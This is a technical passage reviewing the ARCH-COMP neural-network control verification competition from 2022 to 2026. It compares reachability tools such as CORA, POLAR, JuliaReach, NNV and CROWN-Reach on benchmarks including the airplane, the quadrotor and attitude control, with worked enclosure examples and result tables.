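A simple example is a plant with one state variable, x, controlled by a single sigmoid neuron, so that x⁺ = x − σ(x). If x starts between 0 and 2, the true next state lies between −0.5 and 1.119. A tool can enclose the neuron's output in several ways.

- The range alone: the output lies between 0.5 and 0.881. This is exact, but it contains nothing about which state leads to which output.
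- The standard zonotope formula, which takes its slope from the flatter end of the curve: 0.105x + 0.585, plus or minus 0.085.
- The best possible straight-line band: 0.190x + 0.520, plus or minus 0.020.
- A quadratic fitted to ten sample points, as in CORA: −0.0406x² + 0.2733x + 0.4978. The gap to the sigmoid runs from −0.0019 to 0.0022, and from −0.0029 to 0.0032 with CORA's margin.

The next state is x minus the enclosed output.

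| Enclosure of the neuron | Height of the band | Computed next state | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range only | 0.381 | −0.881 to 1.500 | 2.38 |
| Standard zonotope formula | 0.171 | −0.671 to 1.290 | 1.96 |
| Best straight-line band | 0.041 | −0.541 to 1.119 | 1.66 |
| Quadratic | 0.006 | −0.501 to 1.121 | 1.62 |
| True set | 0 | −0.500 to 1.119 | 1.62 |

The range-only enclosure makes the set wider than the initial one, although the controller shrinks the true set. The quadratic enclosure adds almost no extra width. With x = 1 + α, the neuron's output is about 0.7305 + 0.1922α − 0.0406α², plus 0.003β for the error. The state and output share the factor α, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the spread, and only the small β term acts like an unknown disturbance.

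The last column measures the sets themselves. When CORA needs a plain interval, for instance to bound the next neuron's input, it saves time by treating α and α² as unrelated. That would put the interval's lower end at −0.541 here, but the set CORA carries forward stays as tight as before.

For a ReLU neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, the closed formula gives the curve (x + 1)²/4. The ReLU function lies at most 0.25 below this curve and never above it, so the band that encloses it is 0.25 high. This band is half as high as JuliaReach's slanted band and has the same area as NNV's triangle.

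The drawback is that the number of vectors grows quickly. Applying a quadratic creates a new vector for every pair of existing ones, so 100 dependent vectors can become 5,150 after one layer. CORA therefore has to merge or discard vectors, or approximate some layers with straight lines. On the quadrotor in 2022, its developers used quadratics in the first layer only.

### POLAR's Taylor models

POLAR represents the current state as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the coordinates of the starting state plus a remainder interval that covers the error. It also writes the command as a function of these coordinates, which serve the same purpose as the shared factors in CORA. Huang and colleagues prove that for every starting state, the computed model contains the state that the system reaches. This is stronger than a guarantee about the whole set, which would not link each end state to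 its starting state. Huang and colleagues also argue that NNV performs poorly in closed loops because it bounds only the network's range of outputs.

Verisig 2.0 already propagated Taylor models through networks layer by layer. Like the original Verisig, it could not handle ReLU, in this case because a Taylor expansion needs derivatives. Its remainder intervals also grew quickly. POLAR addressed both weaknesses.

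For each activation function, POLAR computes both a Taylor polynomial and a one-variable version of ReachNN*'s Bernstein polynomial, and keeps whichever leaves the smaller remainder when combined with the incoming model. On the sigmoid neuron above, the second-degree Taylor polynomial is off by at most 0.011 and the second-degree Bernstein polynomial by at most 0.021, so POLAR would probably keep the Taylor polynomial. For ReLU, only the Bernstein polynomial is available. On the interval from −1 to 1, its second-degree version is (x + 1)²/4, the same curve that CORA uses, although the two teams derived it differently.

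POLAR also keeps the remainders in symbolic form. It stores the original remainder box with the product of the matrices applied to it, and converts the result to an interval only after the last layer. Each layer's weights rotate and stretch the box, so enclosing the result in a new box at every layer would cause the same wrapping effect as in the oscillator example. The number of matrix products grows with the square of the number of layers, which matters little for networks with three to five layers.

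Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on the quadrotor with each technique switched off in turn. For a small initial set and second-degree models, symbolic remainders cut the final error from 0.00075 to 0.00013 with almost no change in run time. Bernstein polynomials alone cut it to 0.00068. On the largest initial set they tried, POLAR needed both techniques to finish all 50 steps.

Kochdumper and colleagues argue that their sets are tighter than Taylor models because CORA stores errors as vectors and its fitted quadratics follow the activation function better than Taylor expansions do. The fitted quadratic is better for the neuron above, where the Taylor polynomial leaves a band three times as high. POLAR's symbolic remainders provide much of the benefit of storing errors as vectors, but only inside the network. Kochdumper and colleagues also say that JuliaReach loses dependencies when it converts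 Taylor models to zonotopes. This criticism is credible because Christian Schilling, one of JuliaReach's developers, is a co-author.

CORA verified TORA's first controller in 11.4 seconds without splitting the initial set. POLAR split the set into 36 boxes and took 502 seconds. JuliaReach used 240 boxes and took 34 minutes, both unchanged from 2021, and NNV failed. The four teams used different computers, but that cannot explain the 180-fold difference in time between CORA and JuliaReach.

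### Attitude control

The attitude control benchmark is a rigid body, such as a satellite, that a network must turn by applying torques. Three of its six state variables are angular velocities, ω1 to ω3. The other three are Rodrigues parameters, ψ1 to ψ3, which describe the body's orientation with three numbers. The velocity equations are

ω1′ = 0.25(u0 + ω2ω3), ω2′ = 0.5(u1 − 3ω1ω3), ω3′ = u2 + 2ω1ω2,

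where u0, u1 and u2 are the torques. The orientation equations contain products of up to three variables, such as ω2ψ1². All six right-hand sides are polynomials, so a tool built on polynomial sets doesn't have to approximate a sine or cosine.

The network has three layers of 64 neurons with sigmoid activations. Its developers trained it to imitate a known nonlinear controller. It sets the torques every 0.1 seconds for 3 seconds, or 30 control steps. The initial set is a box 0.01 wide in each variable. For example, ω1 starts between −0.45 and −0.44, and ψ2 between 0.85 and 0.86.

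The system must never enter an unsafe box that restricts all six variables, for example ω1 to between −0.2 and 0 and ψ2 to between 0.7 and 0.8. A proof therefore has to show that, at every moment, at least one variable or combination of variables lies outside its unsafe range. According to the benchmark's description, the aim is to show that the specification "does not hold". The tools proved that it does hold, so this wording, which was still there in 2023, is probably a mistake.

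In tests by Huang and colleagues, their tool POLAR took 201 seconds for this benchmark's 30 steps. Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps because its remainders grew rapidly, and NNV ran out of memory after 25 steps despite extensive splitting. In the 2022 competition, CORA verified the benchmark in 1.6 seconds, JuliaReach in 3 and POLAR in 10.5, but NNV could not verify it.

JuliaReach's success suggests that the benchmark does not require curved sets. The error of the best straight line through a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so an interval a tenth as wide gives about a hundredth of the error. A box 0.01 wide probably keeps most neurons in a range where a straight line is nearly exact. The difficulty is tracking how six variables and three torques depend on each other, which a zonotope can do when the dependence is almost linear. The competition has never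 tested these methods on a wider initial set for this plant.

### The 2022 results

In the table, V means verified, F falsified and U unknown.

| Instance | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV | POLAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | V, 2.6 s | V, under 1 s | V, 18.6 s | V, 1.9 s |
| TORA, first controller | V, 11.4 s | V, 34 min | U | V, 502 s |
| TORA, ReLU-tanh | V, 12.4 s | V, 2 s | V, 77 min | V, 0.14 s |
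| TORA, sigmoid | V, 11.4 s | V, 7 s | U | V, 0.39 s |
| Unicycle | V, 3.9 s | V, 93 s | U | V, 4.8 s |
| VerticalCAS, 8 cases | 3 V, 5 F | Simulated 4 cases, 1 s | 3 V, 5 F | Not attempted |
| Single pendulum | F, 1.0 s | F, 0.5 s | F, 1.5 s | F, 0.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | F, 0.8 s | F, 11 s | F, 23.4 s | F, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | F, 0.6 s | F, 2 s | F, 23.2 s | F, 0.2 s |
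| Airplane | F, 1.5 s | F, 9 s | F, 7 s | F, 0.1 s |
| Attitude control | V, 1.6 s | V, 3 s | U | V, 10.5 s |
| Quadrotor | V, 3,943 s | U | U | V, 647 s |
| Spacecraft docking | U | U | U | U |

Every tool falsified the same four rows. These results raise the success rate considerably but are weak evidence about reachability analysis, since three of the tools started from a small part or a single corner of the initial set and CORA relied on simulation. The tools differed more in what they could prove. CORA and POLAR each verified all seven continuous-time instances that any tool could verify, while NNV verified two, one of them only after splitting the initial set into 768 boxes.

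As in earlier editions, the teams used their own computers. POLAR ran on an Apple M1 with 8 GB of memory, JuliaReach on a 1.8 GHz laptop processor with 32 GB, CORA on a faster laptop processor with 64 GB, and NNV on a 12-core desktop processor with 64 GB.

### A shared server from 2023

Outside researchers often cannot reproduce computational results because papers leave out details of the implementation. ARCH-COMP runs a repeatability evaluation to reduce this problem. *ARCH-COMP22 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2022) records that participants submitted material for 25 tools through a Git repository. Most submissions included a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for building a container that holds a program and everything it needs to run.

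*ARCH-COMP23 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2023) describes a new automatic system that runs each submission and gives its developers immediate feedback. In 2023, teams in the neural network category had to submit before they wrote their report. All three tools ran in Docker containers on one server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. ARCH-COMP has kept this arrangement, and *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) again describes containers running on common hardware.

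The benchmarks and specifications were the same as in 2022. CORA, JuliaReach and NNV returned, but POLAR did not, so it has no server times to compare with its 2022 times. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the following times in seconds.

| Instance | Verdict | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | V | 5.70 | 0.47 | 24.98 |
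| TORA, first controller | V | 25.01 | 1,491 | 21.97 |
| TORA, ReLU-tanh | V | 15.21 | 1.47 | 2,149 |
| TORA, sigmoid | V | 12.23 | 5.15 | 4,074 |
| Unicycle | V | 12.73 | 60.86 | U |
| VerticalCAS, average | 3 V, 5 F | 0.12 | 0.95 (2 cases) | 3.18 |
| Single pendulum | F | 2.63 | 0.53 | 2.85 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | F | 3.12 | 1.07 | 45.07 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | F | 6.24 | 5.27 | 43.25 |
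| Airplane | F | 10.85 | 4.75 | 41.75 |
| Attitude control | V | 8.19 | 0.98 | U |
| Quadrotor | V | 358.0 | U | U |
| Spacecraft docking | None | U | U | U |

CORA's own table in the same report gives 3.11 seconds for the airplane and 10.84 for attitude control. Its airplane row has the same figures as the double pendulum row above it, probably because of a copying error, so the summary times given earlier are more likely to be right.

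JuliaReach was the fastest tool on eight of the twelve solved rows, although CORA solved more. CORA's lead on TORA's first controller comes partly from how the tools ran. JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes one after another, at about 6 seconds each. Running them in parallel on the server's 64 cores could, in the ideal case, take about 25 seconds, the same as CORA.

Some of the remaining differences come from what each tool had to do. CORA's random simulations took 5.7 of its 12.7 seconds on the unicycle. On the falsified benchmarks, CORA had to search for a violation, while JuliaReach's developers had chosen the starting point in advance. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present CORA's search as a step towards tools that need no hand-tuned settings or hard-coded counterexamples.

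Run times also changed when the tools moved to common hardware, so comparisons between earlier years can be misleading. CORA took about twice as long on the server as on its developers' laptop for cruise control and TORA's first controller, and three times as long for the unicycle. JuliaReach got faster on most instances, including TORA's first controller, where its time fell from 34 minutes to 25. Neither change is good evidence that a tool improved or got worse. The fall in CORA's quadrotor time from 3,943 to 358 seconds is better evidence of improvement, since the server slowed CORA down on other benchmarks. Its developers credit a new procedure that automatically refines the enclosures of individual neurons.

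Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that two of the three tools, NNV and CORA, verified more instances than in 2022. The tables support this only for NNV, which newly verified two of the TORA controllers. Its developers attribute this to tighter sets for the plant and a faster, coarser way of enclosing the network. On TORA's first controller, NNV went from failing to being the fastest tool. CORA's verdicts are the same in both years. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues count the quadrotor as a gain, but CORA had already verified it in 2022, though more slowly.

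The overall success rate rose from 75% in 2022 to 78.3% in 2023. The 2023 figure can be reproduced by counting each VerticalCAS case separately, which gives 20 instances per tool. CORA settled 19, NNV 16 and JuliaReach 12, or 47 of 60 in total. JuliaReach's count is low because it gets credit on VerticalCAS only for the two violations it simulated. By the same method, these three tools settled 45 of 60 in 2022, exactly 75%, so NNV's two TORA proofs account for the whole increase. POLAR verified as many continuous-time instances as CORA in 2022, but its team skipped all eight VerticalCAS cases, so including it lowers that year's rate to 56 of 80, or 70%.

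## The twelve-state airplane and quadrotor, 2020 to 2026

Two of the competition's plants have twelve state variables, twice as many as any other. The airplane has been in the category since 2020 and the quadrotor since 2022. From 2021 on, every tool that produced a conclusive result for the airplane showed that it violates its requirement. CORA, POLAR and CROWN-Reach all proved that the quadrotor meets its requirement. The quadrotor is therefore the only plant of this size that the category's tools have verified, and the strength of that result depends on which of the twelve variables are uncertain.

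### The airplane and its requirement

Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane, two of OVERT's developers, proposed the airplane in 2020 in a collection of examples that also supplied the two pendulums. The state consists of position, velocity along the aircraft's own axes, the roll, pitch and yaw angles φ, θ and ψ, and three rotation rates. The network reads all twelve values every 0.1 seconds and sets three forces and three turning moments. The horizon is 2 seconds, or 20 control steps. Like the pendulum controllers, the network learned by behaviour cloning, which means imitating an existing controller.

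The model is much simpler than a real aircraft. Mass, gravity and all three moments of inertia equal 1, and the network's force command includes the aerodynamic forces. Because the moments of inertia are equal, the terms coupling the three rotations vanish, and each rotation rate changes only with its own applied moment. Most of the nonlinearity comes from the orientation. Converting the aircraft's velocity into motion relative to the ground takes products of sines and cosines, and the equations for the angles contain tan θ.

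The position and the rotation rates start at zero, while the three velocities and three angles each start anywhere between 0 and 1. All three angles must stay between −1 and 1. The sideways position had to stay within 0.5 of zero until 2023, and the organisers widened that limit to 1 in 2024.

After NNV and ReachNN* failed to finish in 2020, JuliaReach falsified the benchmark in 2021. The table gives the time in seconds each tool has needed to falsify it since then. The first row comes from the developers' own computers and the others from the shared server. CORA has two times for 2023 because its own results table gives 3.1 seconds and the summary of all tools gives 10.9.

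| Edition | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV | Other tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 9 | 7 | POLAR 0.1 |
| 2023 | 3.1 or 10.9 | 4.8 | 41.8 | None |
| 2024 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | CROWN-Reach 6.6, GoTube 1.9 |
| 2025 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 36.0 | CROWN-Reach 5.6 |
| 2026 | 6.8 | 1.9 | Did not enter | CROWN-Reach 6.1 |

### How the airplane breaks its limits

JuliaReach's developers started from the upper corner of the initial set, where all three velocities and all three angles equal 1. The equations give a sideways speed of 1.27 there. At that speed the aircraft would cover 0.5 units in 0.39 seconds and 1 unit in 0.79 seconds. JuliaReach found a violation of the old limit within four control periods (0.4 seconds) and of the new limit within seven (0.7 seconds).

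The second figure shows that the aircraft sped up. Gravity acts vertically in this model, so only the network's forces can change the sideways speed, and on balance they must have pushed the aircraft outwards. A steady opposing force of about 0.8, less than the aircraft's weight, would have stopped it inside the new limit. A starting state with no roll, a pitch of 0.79 and a yaw of 0.96 has a higher sideways speed than the corner, at 1.73.

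The angles can exceed their limit of 1 even sooner, because the initial set already extends to 1. Manzanas Lopez (2022) reports that the pitch angle violates its limit immediately from the upper corner. JuliaReach's developers ignored this violation "to obtain some nontrivial results" and looked at the sideways position instead. To satisfy the requirement, the network would have to keep pitch from rising above 1 from every starting state where it is exactly 1, and do the same for roll and yaw.

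The 2024 change therefore had little chance of making the airplane safe, because it left the angle limits and the initial set as they were. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues altered three requirements that year, and the other two, for the single pendulum and the less robust double pendulum, became provable. Unless the organisers also replaced the airplane's network, the pitch violation remained. NNV's plot from that year zooms in on roll angles between 0.99 and 1.01, which suggests that NNV also found its violation at the edge of the angle limits.

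### Why falsifying the airplane does not test scaling

A falsification follows a single trajectory from a point or a tiny set around it, so the loop has almost no uncertainty to amplify. Extra state variables only slow the simulation slightly. Seven control periods are too few for the wrapping effect or lost correlation to matter when the simulation starts from a single point.

A proof would have to propagate a box that is 1 unit wide in six variables through all 20 steps. Three of those variables are angles, each spanning 57 degrees. The narrowest straight band that contains the sine function over that range is 0.06 high, and the equations multiply several such terms together. Splitting the box would reduce the error, but cutting each of the six ranges into only five parts produces 15,625 boxes.

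NNV falsified the airplane benchmark in every edition from 2022 to 2025 but never reached a verdict on the quadrotor, which has the same number of variables. JuliaReach falsified the airplane in a few seconds each year but has never proved the quadrotor's full requirement.

The falsification times don't measure difficulty well either. NNV took 42 seconds in 2023, 8 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, all on the same server. CORA's time includes its random simulations. These find a violation, which suggests that violations are common in this initial set.

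Testing whether the tools can prove the airplane safe would require an initial set from which it is safe. The reports from 2024 to 2026 describe no attempt to find one.

### The quadrotor and its requirement

In the quadrotor benchmark, x1 and x2 are the horizontal position, x3 is the altitude, and x4 to x6 are the velocities along the craft's own axes. The roll, pitch and yaw angles are x7 to x9, and their rates are x10 to x12. The network has three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it sets a thrust u1 and two torques, u2 for roll and u3 for pitch. The horizon is 5 seconds, or 50 control steps.

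The position, the altitude and the three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4. The three angles and three rotation rates start at zero. The altitude must enter the range from 0.94 to 1.06 and stay there. The wording sets no deadline, but the tools' tables label the instance "reach", so the natural reading is that the altitude must enter the range by the end of the 5 seconds.

A tool can verify this requirement only if its computed set shrinks almost sevenfold in altitude, from the 0.8 span of starting altitudes to the 0.12 height of the goal band. If the set stops growing but does not shrink enough, the tool returns "unknown".

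### How many variables the altitude depends on

The equations that Sasaki and colleagues print show that several of the twelve variables have no direct effect on the altitude. The relevant ones are

x3′ = sin(x8)·x4 − sin(x7)cos(x8)·x5 − cos(x7)cos(x8)·x6,

x7′ = x10 + sin(x7)tan(x8)·x11 + cos(x7)tan(x8)·x12,

x8′ = cos(x7)·x11 − sin(x7)·x12,

x12′ = ((Jx − Jy)/Jz)·x10·x11 + τ/Jz,

where Jx, Jy and Jz are the moments of inertia and τ is the yaw torque.

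1. **Yaw rate.** The benchmark sets Jx = Jy = 0.054 and τ = 0, so x12′ is zero. The yaw rate starts at zero and stays there, which leaves eleven variables that can change.
2. **Horizontal position.** Neither x1 nor x2 appears on the right-hand side of any equation, so where the craft is over the ground has no effect on how it moves.
3. **Yaw angle.** x9 appears only in the equations for x1 and x2. Turning the craft about its vertical axis changes the direction of its horizontal travel and nothing else.

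With a fixed sequence of thrusts and torques, changing x1, x2 or x9 would not affect the altitude. These variables can affect it only because the network uses them to compute its commands.

The same holds for horizontal speed, although x4 and x5 appear in the equation for x3′. Differentiating that equation and substituting the others makes every product of a velocity and a rotation rate cancel. The result is

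x3″ = (g + u1/m)·cos(x7)·cos(x8) − g,

with g = 9.81 and m = 1.4. In level flight this is simply x3″ = u1/m. Tilting the craft by 0.1 radians in one direction lowers the upward acceleration by about 0.05 when u1 is zero.

The physics therefore links the altitude to only five other quantities: the climb rate, the roll and pitch angles, and the roll and pitch rates. Of these six, only the altitude and the climb rate are uncertain at the start. The other uncertain quantities, two horizontal positions and two horizontal speeds, affect the altitude through the network.

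The benchmark is still more than a two-dimensional problem because the network's first command differs across the initial set, and the torques it commands spread the uncertainty into roll and pitch within one control period. The effective dimension is between six and eleven, depending on how strongly the network reacts to horizontal position and speed.

The benchmark supplies the model in its original form, in which the velocities and rotation rates multiply each other, so the tools are not given the simpler equation. A tool that loses track of how these quantities vary together will compute a spread in altitude that cancels out in reality. This probably favours tools that keep dependencies between variables, as all three sound tools that have verified the quadrotor do.

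### The quadrotor results, year by year

The table gives times for the full initial set, except in the JuliaReach column, where the developers reduced it. The 2022 times again come from the developers' own computers.

| Edition | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV | Other tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Verified, 3,943 s | Did not enter | Reduced set, 14 s | Unknown | POLAR verified, 647 s |
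| 2023 | Verified, 358 s | Did not enter | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| 2024 | Verified, 215 s | Verified, 3,465 s | Reduced set, 10 s | Unknown | GoTube, 7.9 s at 90% confidence |
| 2025 | Verified, 30 s | Verified, 3,485 s | Reduced set, 11 s | Unknown | None |
| 2026 | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Reduced set, 10 s | Did not enter | None |

GoTube's figure is a statistical result, so it does not belong with the proofs. The tool immrax, which entered in 2025, has no quadrotor result.

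CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions and the plant with Taylor models. It splits the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1,024 subsets and analyses them in parallel, at an average of one every 3.4 seconds. The time has barely changed in three editions, so the developers have probably left the analysis as it was.

If the six factors follow the order of the state variables, CROWN-Reach divides each of the two horizontal positions into eight and leaves the vertical velocity whole. Dividing the horizontal positions multiplies the number of subsets by 64. The plant's equations do not contain these positions, so dividing them can only help by tightening the enclosure of the network. Much of CROWN-Reach's time would then go to computing the network's response to variables that have no physical effect on the altitude.

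JuliaReach proves the requirement only when each of the six uncertain variables starts between −0.004 and 0.004. Each range is 100 times narrower than the original, so the reduced set has 10⁻¹² of the original volume. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years if they ran one after another at 10 seconds each.

That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because JuliaReach can likely handle a larger set than the one it has verified. The developers used an error tolerance of 10⁻⁸ for this run in 2022. Since 2024 they have used 10⁻¹ with a lower polynomial order in time, and the proof still succeeds. If JuliaReach could verify boxes ten times as wide at the same speed, a full proof would take a million runs, which is about 116 days in sequence or two days on the server's 64 cores. The developers give no result for any size between ±0.004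 and ±0.4, so it is impossible to tell how close JuliaReach is to a full proof.

The competition has also changed how it records this result, although JuliaReach's capability stayed the same. The 2024 table marks the quadrotor as verified on a "small" initial set, while the 2025 and 2026 tables mark it as unknown.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute NNV's failure, like all of its other undecided benchmarks in 2025, to the conservativeness of its approach, but they do not say whether the network or the plant was the main source.

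### Why CORA became faster

CORA's time fell from 3,943 seconds in 2022 to 30 in 2025, a 130-fold reduction. The reasons differ from year to year.

The drop to 358 seconds in 2023 has the clearest cause, the automatic refinement of individual neurons. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CORA cannot verify the quadrotor if it approximates every neuron with a straight line. The refinement method, by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff, uses sensitivity analysis to choose where to apply a more precise approximation. Simulation took 5 of the 358 seconds, so the proof took nearly all the time.

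CORA's time fell by a factor of 1.7 between 2023 and 2024. Its times on TORA's first controller and the unicycle fell by factors of 1.7 and 1.6, so the improvement was general. It could have come from faster code, different settings or both.

The sevenfold reduction in 2025 is harder to explain because the hardware and the benchmark were unchanged. CORA's time on the more robust of the two navigation controllers also fell sevenfold, from 13.9 to 2.0 seconds, but its other results improved less. Verification became 1.5 times as fast for TORA's first controller and 3.9 times as fast for its ReLU-tanh controller, and did not speed up for the unicycle. The only explanation on record is the CORA developers' statement that they "fine-tuned parameters for all benchmarks" to balance precision against computation time. They do not name the settings that changed for the quadrotor. The obvious candidates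 are the time step of the plant analysis and the network parameters, which their 2023 description mentions.

If tuning is the explanation, the earlier runs computed their sets more precisely than the proof required. In that case, 30 seconds of computation is enough once someone has found suitable settings by trial, but that time excludes the search for them. In 2024 the organisers proposed a comparison on unseen benchmarks with no tuning allowed, which would measure this effort, but neither later edition included one. The 2026 time of 33 seconds is about 10% slower than the year before, so the gains appear to have stopped for now.

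### What the quadrotor proof covers

Tools have verified a twelve-dimensional system, if "twelve-dimensional" refers to the model. CORA and CROWN-Reach had to handle all the coupled equations over 50 evaluations of the network, and their reachable sets had to end inside a narrow band. POLAR, CORA and CROWN-Reach represent sets in different ways and returned the same verdict, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

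Six of the twelve state variables start at exact values, so the initial set has zero volume in the twelve-dimensional state space. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that the guarantee holds for a twelve-dimensional region of starting states. Real craft are never exactly level and still, but the proof does not cover a quadrotor that starts with a roll of 0.01 radians or is already rotating slightly.

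Adding even small ranges for those six variables could greatly increase the run time of a tool that depends on splitting. If CROWN-Reach had to halve each of them, its 1,024 subsets would become 65,536, and the run would take about 62 hours at the present rate. CORA verified the quadrotor without splitting the initial set in 2022, so it might handle small ranges with a much smaller increase in run time. No edition has included this change, although it would be simple to make and would directly measure how the tools scale with dimension.

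The requirement restricts only the altitude, so a craft could satisfy it while drifting sideways without limit or turning steadily about its vertical axis. The model omits wind, sensor noise and motor delay. It also assumes exact symmetry. If Jx and Jy differed even slightly, the yaw rate would no longer stay at zero whenever the craft rolls and pitches at once, and the proof would not apply to that craft.

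## 2024: CROWN-Reach, GoTube and controllers trained to be verifiable

The sixth edition took place in Boulder on 3 July 2024, with five tools and twelve benchmarks. It is numbered eighth in the abstract by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, but sixth in the body of the report. CORA, JuliaReach and NNV returned, and the new tools were CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and GoTube, from the Vienna company DatenVorsprung. The organisers kept the ten benchmarks of 2023, changed the requirements of three, and added a navigation task and CartPole, in which a moving cart must balance a pole.

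### Three looser requirements

According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the organisers modified existing benchmarks "to make them more challenging", but the 2023 definitions show that every change made the requirement easier to satisfy.

| Benchmark | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | Starting angle from 1.0 to 1.2 | From 1.0 to 1.175 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | All four variables stay between −1.0 and 1.7 for 1 s | Between −1.7 and 2 |
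| Double pendulum, more robust controller | All four variables stay between −0.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s | Between −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Airplane | Sideways position within 0.5 of zero | Within 1 of zero |

The double pendulum has two links, each with its own motor. Its two angles and two angular speeds all start between 1.0 and 1.3. Both controllers act 20 times, the less robust one every 0.05 seconds and the more robust one every 0.02 seconds. Their requirements also differ, so the less robust controller can meet its requirement when the more robust one does not, as has been the case since 2024.

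The tools' work did become "more challenging" in 2024. In 2023 all of these systems violated their requirements, so a tool only had to find one violating trajectory for each instance. In 2024 the single pendulum and the less robust double pendulum controller met their requirements, and a tool had to prove this for the whole initial set. JuliaReach falsified the less robust double pendulum in 5 seconds in 2023, but needed 72 boxes and 1,520 seconds to verify it in 2024. CORA's result for the same system went from "falsified" to "unknown".

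### The results of 2024

The table gives times in seconds, with V for verified, F for falsified and U for unknown. GoTube's verdicts hold only with 90% confidence.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | V, 4.7 | V, 2.6 | V, 90.5 | V, 0.8 | V, 25.0 |
| TORA, first controller | V, 15.0 | V, 2.8 | V, 5.0 | V, 184 | V, 19.6 |
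| TORA, ReLU-tanh | V, 12.4 | V, 5.8 | V, 2.6 | V, 0.2 | V, 282 |
| TORA, sigmoid | V, 9.0 | V, 6.2 | V, 1.4 | V, 1.3 | V, 411 |
| Unicycle | V, 7.9 | V, 9.7 | V, 3.5 | V, 36.7 | U |
| Single pendulum | V, 3.7 | V, 0.6 | V, 2.2 | V, 14.0 | V, 471 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | U, 5.8 | V, 68.5 | V, 5.7 | V, 1,520 | U |
| Double pendulum, more robust | F, 4.4 | F, 1.2 | F, 1.2 | F, 1.0 | U |
| Attitude control | V, 6.5 | V, 3.3 | V, 10.8 | V, 4.5 | U |

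Counting each controller and each VerticalCAS case separately gives 23 instances. GoTube decided 22 of them, CROWN-Reach 21, CORA 19, and JuliaReach and NNV 15 each. These counts exclude proofs for a reduced initial set.

According to the abstract of the 2024 report, the results improved on the previous year's. The three returning tools did run faster in some cases, but on the 20 instances that both years share, they reached 46 of a possible 60 verdicts, down from 47 in 2023. NNV became about eight times as fast on TORA's ReLU-tanh controller and ten times as fast on the sigmoid one, though it still had to split the initial sets into 768 and 384 boxes.

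NNV falsified both double pendulum controllers in 2023, but its 2024 table lists both as unknown with a time of 0.000 seconds, as it does for all eight of NNV's unknown instances. The developers probably did not run these instances, since a single trajectory is enough to falsify the more robust controller.

### How CROWN-Reach works

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, a verifier for standalone neural networks, to closed-loop systems. Its developers had not published a paper on the algorithm by the 2026 edition, but the competition reports describe its main parts.

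1. **Search for a violation.** The tool simulates trajectories from sampled starting states. If one breaks the requirement, the instance is falsified.
2. **Bound the network.** Otherwise, it computes two linear functions of the state for each output of the network, one that is never above the output and one that is never below it.
3. **Join the bounds to the plant model.** It combines these functions symbolically with the Taylor models that describe the current set of states, so the command remains a function of the state.
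4. **Move the plant.** The Flow* library encloses the motion over one control period in new Taylor models.
5. **Split.** If the final set is too wide, the tool cuts the initial set into smaller boxes and analyses them in parallel.

The bounds in the second item come from a method called CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by a group that includes CROWN-Reach's developers, explains that CROWN replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines that enclose it. CROWN then works backwards from the output to the input. The upper bound uses a neuron's upper line where the neuron pushes the output up, and its lower line where it pushes the output down.

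POLAR and CORA work through the network from input to output, approximating each neuron as they reach it. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, argue that a forward pass with linear approximations accumulates error because it chooses each approximation without regard to later layers. A backward pass accounts for those layers and often gives much tighter bounds for moderate extra computation.

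A small example shows what the linear bounds and the splitting each contribute. The plant is x⁺ = x + u, the starting state is between −1 and 1, and the controller has two neurons, u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The controller outputs −x, so the true next state is always 0. For a ReLU neuron with input z between −1 and 1, the upper bound is the line 0.5z + 0.5, and the lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

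| Method | Bounds on u | Computed next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges only | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | −0.5x − 0.5 to −0.5x + 0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0.5 | −x − 0.5 to −x + 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Initial set split at zero | Exactly −x on each half | Exactly 0 |

CROWN-Reach can use a variant called α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound. In the third row, the two bounds on u have the same slope, so together they give the function −x plus an error between −0.5 and 0.5, which is the form of a Taylor model. Splitting removes all the error here because neither neuron changes sign within a half. In a real network, some neurons will still change sign within a box, so splitting removes only part of the error.

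Flow* must then find a polynomial that approximates the plant's motion and prove a bound on its error. Shen and Chou summarise the standard procedure, Picard iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the current guess into the plant's equation and integrates. For the plant x′ = −x, a starting state x0 between −1 and 1, and a time step of 0.1, two iterations give the polynomial x0(1 − t + t²/2).

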